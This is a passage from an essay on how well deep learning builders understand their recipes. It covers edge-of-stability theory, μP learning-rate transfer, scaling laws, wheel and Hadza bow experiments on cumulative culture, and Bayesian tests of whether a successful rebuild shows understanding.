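In 2021 Cohen and colleagues could not explain why the swings stop growing. Damian and others later explained it with a term that textbook analyses leave out. The loss at a distance x from the valley floor, measured in the steepest direction, is about S x²/2 higher than on the floor, where S is the sharpness. Because S varies along the valley, the gradient also pushes the weights along it towards smaller S. The force is proportional to x², so a swing ten times as large pushes a hundred times as hard. This push has the same direction on both sides of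 the valley, so it accumulates while the swings cancel out. Growing swings therefore move the weights to a flatter place, where the swings shrink.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this to predict where training goes. In the catapult model, each step changes the curvature by lr × (a − c × x²), where a is the curvature's natural drift. The curvature can stay level on average only if x² averages a/c. With a = 2 and c = 20, that average is 0.1, which means swings of about 0.3. Once they knew the average, they could leave the individual swings out of the calculation and follow a smooth path between them:

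direction = −(gradient of the loss + ½ × average x² × gradient of the sharpness)

They call this path the central flow. They computed it for six kinds of small network, including a Transformer, and compared it with real training. In the run they examined most closely, the weights stayed near the predicted path, while the usual approximation, which ignores the swings, moved further and further away. The predicted size of the swings was also right.

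A similar equation for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, predicts that when the learning rate is large, doubling it leaves the actual step size unchanged. This is because the swings get bigger, which quadruples the average of squared gradients. A higher learning rate still helps, but only by steering the weights towards flatter regions where larger steps are possible. The equation gets less accurate as the learning rate grows, so these predictions are approximate.

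The equation also allows an ablation that is impossible in a real training run. Cohen, Damian and colleagues switched off only the push towards flatter regions. The altered path led into sharper regions, where the steps were smaller and the loss fell more slowly.

These explanations are fully causal, but they cover a narrow setting. The derivation is informal and relies on the experimental finding that the sharpness stays near 2/lr. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) tries to explain that threshold using a quantity defined on pairs of consecutive steps. No one has explained why the sharpness of realistic networks tends to rise at all. The theory also assumes that every step uses all the data, whereas builders train on batches. Larger learning rates and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness in such runs, but Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness doesn't always settle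 at a fixed level.

### Carrying a learning rate to a wider model

Testing several learning rates on a full-size model is expensive, so builders would like to tune a small model and reuse its settings. But the best learning rate usually changes with width. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to correct for this while studying what networks learn as their width grows without limit. They derived their rules, called the maximal update parametrization (μP), by requiring that neither the activations nor the change each training step makes to them vanish or explode as the network gets wider.

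In a hidden layer, each output is a sum over all n inputs. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so if the inputs are about 1 in size and all the moves push the output the same way, the output changes by about n times the learning rate. At a width of 256 and a rate of 0.004, the change is about 1. At a width of 4,096, the same rate would change the output by about 16, so to keep the change at about 1, the rate must fall to 0.004/16 = 0.00025. The embedding layer looks up a stored list of numbers for each token instead of summing across the width, so its rate should stay at 0.004.

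*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compares these rules with a standard approach that lowers the learning rate equally for all layers. The table applies both to a model whose best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.004.

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096, μP | Width 4,096, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden and last layers | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
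| Learning rate, embedding and normalization layers | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.00025 |
| Variance of starting weights, hidden layers | 1/256 | 1/4,096 | 1/4,096 |
| Variance of starting weights, last layer | 1/256 | 1/65,536 | 1/4,096 |

μP also divides attention scores by the size of each attention head, where the standard approach divides by its square root. Both approaches keep the product of learning rate and weight decay constant, so a decay of 0.01 in the hidden layers becomes 0.16.

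Yang and others reported in 2022 that the best learning rate fell as Transformers got wider when they trained them with ordinary settings. With μP, the best rate hardly changed, so a builder could predict a good rate for a wide model from a narrow one.

The reason the method works is less clear, because its derivation rests on assumptions that don't hold in practice. It assumes that training takes few steps compared with the network's width, but real runs take many more steps than the network is wide. It assumes a fixed amount of data, but builders usually give larger models more. It also assumes that weight updates line up fully with the activations, which they never do. Even when updates are stable, the best learning rate may change as the network gets wider. Researchers have ruled this out only in restricted cases, such as certain linear networks.

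Kalra and Barkeshli tested which of μP's rules matter. μP differs from the standard approach in four ways, and they trained GPT-type models with all 16 combinations, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. The standard approach matched μP when given that higher rate, and μP became unstable with a lower one. Two of the other three changes made the standard approach less reliable when added alone.

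Yang and Hu's reasoning justifies a higher learning rate for the embedding layer but doesn't predict what happens when that rate is too low. Besides the expected delay, too low a rate made training unstable, and lowering the rate early in a μP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher. The theory led to a recipe that works, but an ablation was still needed to find out which part of the recipe was responsible.

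Transfer also depended on warmup, which the derivation leaves out. In 10,000-step runs with warmups of 1–5%, the results were so noisy that the best rate at one width was little help in choosing the rate for the next. At 10% the results were smoother and the best rate varied less between widths. Kalra and Barkeshli, who used 20% in their main experiments, attribute the difference to warmup's effect on sharpness. Roitman's handbook gives 1–5%, the range that transferred poorly, as typical. But 5% is 500 steps in these runs and 50,000 in a million-step run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the percentage or the number of warmup steps matters. Kalra and Barkeshli also ran each configuration with a single seed, on models of up to about a billion weights.

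Transfer was less reliable when Kalra and Barkeshli increased the data along with the model, at 20 tokens per weight. With weight decay, the best learning rate under μP drifted down as the width grew. Lowering the decay for longer runs reduced the drift but changed how sensitive the loss was to the learning rate. Kosson and others have argued that weight decay is central to transfer, yet some of Kalra and Barkeshli's versions transferred reliably without it.

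Builders can also choose a learning rate without μP by finding the best one for several small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to the large model. The searches take a lot of compute, and the curve may fail outside the range they tested. This method could work even if nobody knew why the learning rate depends on size. μP adds a reason to treat some layers differently from others, and that reason held up for the embedding layer.

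### Scaling laws

Builders use fitted curves to predict the loss as well. Within a family of similar architectures, the final loss follows a simple formula:

loss = floor + A / N^α

N can be the number of weights, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The builder fits the floor, A and α to the results of small runs.

Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34, and the fitted floor is 1.70. The part of the loss above the floor is 1.00, then 0.80, then 0.64, so each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of it. The builder can therefore predict, before paying for a run with 1,000 units, that it should end at about 1.70 + 0.51 = 2.21. With only three runs and three numbers to fit, almost any smooth, flattening curve would match perfectly, so a serious forecast needs more runs.

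Scaling laws also help builders divide a budget between a larger model and more data. The figure of 20 tokens per weight that Kalra and Barkeshli used comes from experiments by Hoffmann and others. For SmolLM3's three billion weights, that would be 60 billion tokens, but Hugging Face used nearly 190 times as many. The extra training can be worthwhile because the rule accounts only for training compute, and a small model trained for longer takes less compute to use afterwards than a larger one.

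Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines α, and no current theory can reliably calculate α before training. Simon and colleagues list several proposed explanations, most of them based on structure in the data, though the architecture and the optimizer may also matter. They compare regularities like this power law to Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

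A scaling law passes part of the interventionist test, because it correctly predicts the effect of changing the scale. But it doesn't explain the effect, and a builder who changes the data or the architecture may have to fit the curve again. Predicting the loss also isn't enough to predict what the model can do. Sigmoid attention, for example, did far worse on tests than expected from its loss.

### The case for a scientific theory

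Simon and colleagues regard all three results as early parts of a theory they call "learning mechanics". They expect it to resemble physics and to predict broad quantities, such as the loss and the sharpness, without tracking every weight. Jeremy Cohen, who led the work on the limit of stability, is one of the paper's 14 authors, so the theorists are partly assessing their own progress.

They describe five lines of evidence. One is that researchers can solve some simple networks exactly, including networks without nonlinear functions, like the one in Rahimi's speech. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and others showed that, from suitable starting weights, such a network learns the strongest components of its task first and the weakest last. This exact account of an idealized case was three years old when Rahimi presented much the same behaviour as a sign of how poorly people understand gradient descent.

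Theorists also study networks of infinite width or depth, which can be easier to analyse than real ones. This work showed that the scale of a network's output can determine how it learns. The weights of a small test network moved a long way and lined up with the relevant features when its output was multiplied by 0.1, but they hardly moved when the multiplier was 30, even though the loss still fell.

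A third line of work includes simple laws, such as scaling laws and the 2/lr plateau. A fourth includes theories of hyperparameters, such as μP, and an explanation of Goyal and others' rule that the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size. The theory supports this rule for SGD, but for Adam it suggests only doubling the learning rate when the batch size quadruples.

The last line of evidence is that different systems often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical images from the same random noise. If the details of the architecture matter so little, a simple explanation may cover many systems. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent similarity of internal representations in language and vision models depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

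They also answer people who think such a theory is impossible or unimportant. One objection is that researchers have tried for decades and would have found it by now. They reply that large networks are recent, that theorists can measure far more in them, and that many more people now work on the problem. These points are true, but they would be just as true if no such theory existed.

They have a better reply to the objection that theorists only understand toy networks. They argue that a theory of one part of a language model can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole, and cite scaling laws, μP and optimizers designed with theory in mind. People who build models can check this themselves. μP is also evidence against Recht's scepticism about optimization theory, though he may not see it that way. Most of μP's benefit turned out to come from one rule.

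Some sceptics say that a theory of training misses what matters, which is a model's behaviour or the structure of its data. Simon and colleagues answer that researchers need to study all three, much as physics, biology and psychology study different levels of the same creature. Others expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that experts working with AI are more likely to make breakthroughs than AI alone, and that people who oversee AI systems need a theory they can follow. The claim about breakthroughs is only a forecast, and the paper gives little evidence for it.

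The paper's optimism is about the future. Its authors point out, as LeCun does, that technology has often come before theory. They concede that people still find training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. In a paragraph that cites Rahimi, they write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

### How much of a recipe this covers

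A recipe such as Hugging Face's billion-weight baseline contains some choices that these results inform and others that they barely touch.

| Choice | What theory or a fitted law offers | What builders still find by trial |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How to change it with width and batch size | A good value for the small model |
| Model size and amount of data | The loss to expect and a way to divide the budget | The numbers in the law |
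| Warmup | Reasons why high learning rates need it | How long it should last |
| Weight decay | Its effect on the pace of learning | Its value, especially for longer runs |
| Optimizer | Partial accounts of how Adam behaves | Which optimizer works best |
| Attention, SwiGLU and normalization layers | Partial explanations of their benefits | Whether a replacement will help |
| Mixture of training data | Very little | Nearly everything |

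Theory is best at predicting how one number should change when a builder changes another, such as the width or the batch size. It is much weaker at predicting the effect of replacing one part with another. Simon and colleagues list as open questions why Adam and Muon do better than SGD on language models, and whether solvable networks can help explain attention, normalization and gated layers.

Even in areas the theory covers well, a builder may not use it. Hugging Face chose SmolLM3's learning rate by comparing trial runs, and the theory could not have predicted that rate without at least some runs on a smaller model. The theory is even less useful for choosing the mixture of training data. Simon and colleagues mention tools for designing datasets only as a goal.

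## What a successful rebuild shows about the builder's understanding

Psychologists and anthropologists have tested how well people understand the things they make, using objects much simpler than deep learning systems. In the best-known experiment, people made a device steadily faster but seemed to understand it no better than before.

### Chains of people improving a wheel

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. Their device was a four-spoked wheel that rolled a metre down a sloping track. Each spoke had a weight with 12 possible positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. French students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next student then saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if their own wheels, and those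 of the next student, were fast.

The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins and how good a start it gets. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, while weights further out at the top and on the downhill side give it a better start, so the best wheel is a compromise between the two.

After the five attempts, each student saw ten pairs of wheels and had to say which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that neither would. Five pairs tested the first principle and five the second. This is close to the interventionist test of an explanation because the students had to predict the effect of a change.

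Over 14 chains of students, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154, so the fifth students had closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' speed and the maximum. But they knew no more about the wheel than the first students did. The average test score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first student and 4.5 for the fifth. Both scores show some knowledge of the wheel, since guessing among the three answers would give 3.3.

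In another 14 chains, students also passed on a short written theory. Speed rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding still barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one covering both principles. Another 32 got one covering a single principle, and 18 got an irrelevant one.

Students who inherited a theory about one principle did better on the questions about it and worse on the questions about the other. The theory seems to have narrowed what they tried. Those who had read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw how an unbalanced one would behave. Students with no theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap.

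A builder who believes warmup exists to protect Adam's running averages has little reason to try it with an optimizer that keeps none, so they may never find out that it helps there too.

### Whether the test measured understanding

A group in Lyon that includes François Osiurak disagreed with these conclusions. They think people improve tools largely through technical reasoning, an ability to work out how physical objects behave, often without words. Osiurak and Reynaud complain in *The elephant in the room* that most accounts of technological progress concentrate on teaching and imitation and neglect this ability.

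*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group's account of its reply, points out that "no difference" was never the right answer in the 2019 test. Students who expected all three answers to be equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those marks. If they did, a score of 4.5 means they got 67% of the other 6.7 questions right, compared with 50% from guessing between two wheels. They may therefore have understood more than their scores suggest. But every student in the chain had the same three options, so this doesn't by itself explain why the scores didn't rise.

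The Lyon group built its own wheel, wrote two 24-question tests without the "no difference" option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, participants' understanding of the wheel improved along with its speed.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) then ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Wheel speed rose again, but the two measures of understanding gave different results. Scores on the wheel-comparison test were unrelated to the speed of people's own wheels. The written theories improved over the first four people in each chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the comparison test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

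The written theories may be an even worse measure of understanding, because everyone except the first person in each chain had read somebody else's theory, so some of the improvement could be copying. A person who writes down a correct theory but can't pick the faster of two wheels is much like a researcher who cites internal covariate shift but can't predict anything from it.

All three groups found that the wheels improved, but they disagree about whether understanding improved too. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a later review, still takes such research to show that people can improve a technology without accurate causal understanding, as long as they copy what succeeds. That seems right if the claim is only that their understanding needn't be accurate. Morin, a critic quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without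 Really Understanding It*, objects that imperfect understanding is not the same as none, and the students did avoid changes that would obviously slow the wheel.

### Hadza bow-makers

The wheel was new to the students, and they had only five attempts. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked a similar question about experts. The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows they make themselves, and boys start making them as young as three. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps and asked them to predict how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. For example, they asked whether the arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the string sat further from the inside of the bow.

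The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs in bow design and not others. Older men did no better than younger ones, and no one stood out as significantly more knowledgeable. Some design choices seemed to be guided by custom rather than performance.

This study is in some ways better evidence than the wheel, because Hadza bow-makers clearly succeed. Over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and their bows provide most of the meat in their diet. Yet decades of successful practice evidently don't supply the missing knowledge, possibly because a person learns little about a feature that everyone makes the same way. A bow-maker who has never varied the position of the string has no experience to draw on when asked about it. The same is true of an engineer who has only used the three AdamW settings that recur from Llama to DeepSeek.

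Harris doesn't think the results favour imitation alone. He told ASU News that the two accounts are not mutually exclusive, and that people were more likely to have causal knowledge of some key features of the bow than of others.

### How far the comparison goes

Like these people, deep learning builders inherit a design with too many parts to explore, change a few of them, and keep what works better. But builders can also run ablations, repeat a run with several seeds, and measure quantities such as sharpness during training. A student with five attempts and four weights could hardly do this, and a bow-maker can't make two bows from identical pieces of wood. We should therefore expect deep learning builders to know more about which parts of their designs matter.

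Engineers can use ablations to find which parts of a recipe matter, but they learn less about why. They can also copy much more exactly than a bow-maker can. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* defends the view that people pass on designs accurately because each learner partly works them out again. A builder who fills gaps in a paper may well do this, but one who downloads the code doesn't need to, so in this respect deep learning requires less understanding than bow-making.

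The wheel experiment also covers only one kind of progress. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) distinguishes improving a design within fixed physical principles from introducing a new principle. Early bicycles with pedals on the front wheel got faster as the wheel got bigger, until they became dangerously unstable. Makers escaped this limit by adding a chain drive, which they could not have arrived at by adjusting the wheel. By this distinction, the wheel experiment resembles tuning hyperparameters and provides little evidence about inventing new components. SwiGLU was a new component, and its inventor had no explanation for why it worked, so a lack of understanding doesn't always prevent that kind of progress either.

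### How much one success should count

Suppose we know only that someone has rebuilt a system. This is evidence that they understand it only to the extent that people who don't understand it would fail. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the builder understands the recipe before we hear the result, a the success rate of people who understand it, and b the success rate of people who don't. After a success, the probability is

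p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that the builder understands why the recipe works (p), and that a rebuild has a 95% chance of succeeding with that understanding (a) and an 80% chance without it (b). A success raises the probability that the builder understands the recipe only slightly, to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.4), or about 54%, whereas a failure would lower it much more, to 20%.

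The next table shows how the result changes with the task. All the success rates are invented, and the starting probability is 50% throughout.

| Task | Success if they understand | Success if they don't | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the published code | 99% | 97% | 51% | 25% |
| Rebuild from the full recipe | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Move the recipe to less precise hardware | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
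| Use it on a new kind of data | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| Rebuild with key settings withheld | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Train a model ten times as wide | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |

Success on a harder task is stronger evidence of understanding only if the added difficulty mainly hinders people who don't understand the recipe, so the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of a to b, not on how impressive the result is. In the table, the ratio is smaller for new data than for greater width because theory predicts how the learning rate should change with width but offers little help with data.

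Nobody has measured a and b for real builders, but the overall success rate sets a limit. The formula's denominator is that overall rate, and a can't exceed 100%, so the probability after a success can never be higher than

p / overall success rate

Raff rebuilt 27 of the 28 deep learning papers he attempted (96%). If he understood half of them beforehand, a success could raise the probability that he understood a particular paper from 50% to at most 52%, however much his success rate differed between papers he understood and papers he didn't. When almost every attempt succeeds, a success is little evidence that the builder understood the recipe.

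The starting probability of 50% may be too high, because researchers have held wrong or incomplete explanations of several popular tricks. If it is 10%, a success with the full recipe raises it to only 12%. Five independent successes would raise 50% to 70%, but repeated successes usually aren't independent, because a patient builder who is good at finding bugs will tend to succeed every time.

A successful rebuild should reveal more about the builder's understanding when the builder doesn't have the recipe. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* argues that someone who finds a discarded tool can work out how its maker built it by reasoning about its shape and purpose, but that this becomes implausible when the construction is opaque. Trained weights are highly opaque, since nobody can simply read the learning rate off them. A team that rebuilds a system from the weights and a vague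 paper must have supplied the missing parts of the recipe itself.

A successful builder may have found the missing details by search, however. Suppose the paper leaves out two settings, each with five plausible values, and only one of the 25 combinations works. A builder who can work out one of the settings needs at most five runs to find the other. A builder who knows nothing has a 20% chance of success in five runs. If the two kinds of builder are equally likely at the start, a success within five runs raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 83%. If the limit is 25 runs, both kinds will succeed, so a success leaves the probability at 50%. Anyone using a rebuild to test understanding must therefore limit the number of runs, or at least count them.

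Help from others raises b in the same way. A builder can now get missing details from public code or an AI agent, so a rebuild is probably weaker evidence of understanding today than it was in 2017. Even a builder who understands the recipe may have succeeded for another reason, as the gains from random rewards show.

### Tests that separate the two groups

A better test asks builders to predict an ablation before anyone runs it. They write down whether removing or replacing a part will make the result better, worse or about the same, and by how much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people with an explanation get 70% of such predictions right and people without one get 40%. Someone who gets eight out of ten right has then produced a result that is 22 times as likely with an explanation as without:

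(0.7 / 0.4)⁸ × (0.3 / 0.6)² ≈ 22

That raises a probability of 50% to about 96%.

People can score well for the wrong reasons. They may remember a published ablation, so the questions should be about new changes. They may also know that most changes don't help. In Zhao and colleagues' test at 1.2 billion weights, always predicting "no clear improvement" would have been right for 13 of 19 changes. It helps to ask about cases where the answer reverses, such as how Polyak and Nesterov momentum affect the highest safe learning rate.

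Laboratories could do this with little extra work, since they already run many ablations and would only need to collect predictions before running them. The results would also help show whether experts with good intuition have a partial explanation or just a good memory, a question Rahimi and LeCun left open.

Another test is to plant a fault and ask the builder to find the cause. Suppose someone removes both of Adam's bias corrections. With the usual settings and a steady gradient, the first step is then 3.2 times as long as it should be. This factor peaks at about 6.6 around the twelfth step, and most of the excess is gone by the thousandth. A builder who knows what the corrections do can recognise this pattern from the step lengths, but one who believes that removing them makes early steps too small will look for the cause elsewhere.

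A builder could also fix the run without finding the bug. With a warmup of 2,000 steps, the learning rate at the twelfth step is only 0.6% of its peak, so an update 6.6 times too large does no harm. The model would train well and the rebuild would count as a success, with the bug still in the code.

A planted fault is also an imperfect test, because an experienced engineer may find it by recognising the symptom from an earlier project or by comparing the code line by line with a working copy. The fault should therefore be unusual, and the builder shouldn't have a working copy.

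The third test is to change the setting and ask the builder to adapt the recipe in a few runs. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works can keep succeeding as long as nothing changes. Generations of cooks have prepared manioc by steps whose purpose they did not know. But if the usual materials run out or the tool is needed for a new job, people will often need to know why the technique worked to adjust it. The paper compares this to Plato's traveller, who is better off knowing both which road leads to Larissa and why it leads there.

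Weight decay is a small example. Suppose a builder wants the weights that feed a normalization layer to rotate half as far per step once their lengths have settled. Halving the learning rate isn't enough, because the angle depends on the square root of lr × λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient, so the builder has to halve λ as well. A builder who knows this can make the change without running trials, while one who knows only that λ is usually 0.1 has to search.

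Each of these tests measures understanding of only the parts it covers. The students who knew about inertia but not balance partly understood the wheel, and a builder may likewise understand the learning rate without knowing why gating helps. It makes more sense to ask which changes a person can predict than whether they understand the recipe.

### Whether skill is a kind of understanding

One could object that an engineer who can rebuild a system, keep it running and repair it when it breaks understands it in the sense that matters, even if they can't give a theory of it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something doesn't consist in knowing facts about it. Technical reasoning, as the Lyon group describes it, is similar in that it works without words and carries over between situations. Raff's "functional understanding" of the papers he implemented may be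 of this kind.

Tests can miss such knowledge. In Gothenburg, people moved sliders on a screen, and many were surprised to discover a real wheel in front of them. Högberg and colleagues contrast this with a lifetime of handling bows. A Hadza bow-maker may string a bow correctly by feel and still answer a question about it incorrectly.

But an engineer can pass all three tests without putting a theory into words, by pointing to the run that will do better, finding the fault, or adjusting the settings. If they can do this for changes they have never met before, their skill includes real knowledge of causes, and it would be pedantic to deny that they understand. If they can do it only for familiar changes, they have experience, which is valuable but may fail without warning. A rebuild from a full recipe doesn't show which they have, because it requires no unfamiliar change.

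Even a skill that passes the tests is harder for other people to check or learn than an explanation. Derex and others object in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far* that Osiurak and Reynaud neglect the time and energy people would need to acquire skills without special abilities for learning from others. Rahimi had a similar worry when he asked experts for teachable nuggets.

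The original claim covers anyone who cannot correctly say why a recipe works, including a skilled engineer with no explanation or a false one. Whether lacking a correct explanation matters depends on what the engineer changes next. Someone who knew only from experience which learning rate suited Qiu and colleagues' model would have had no reason to lower it when switching from normalization to Dynamic Tanh, and the run would have diverged. An engineer who thought normalization works by allowing larger steps would at least have tried a lower rate first.
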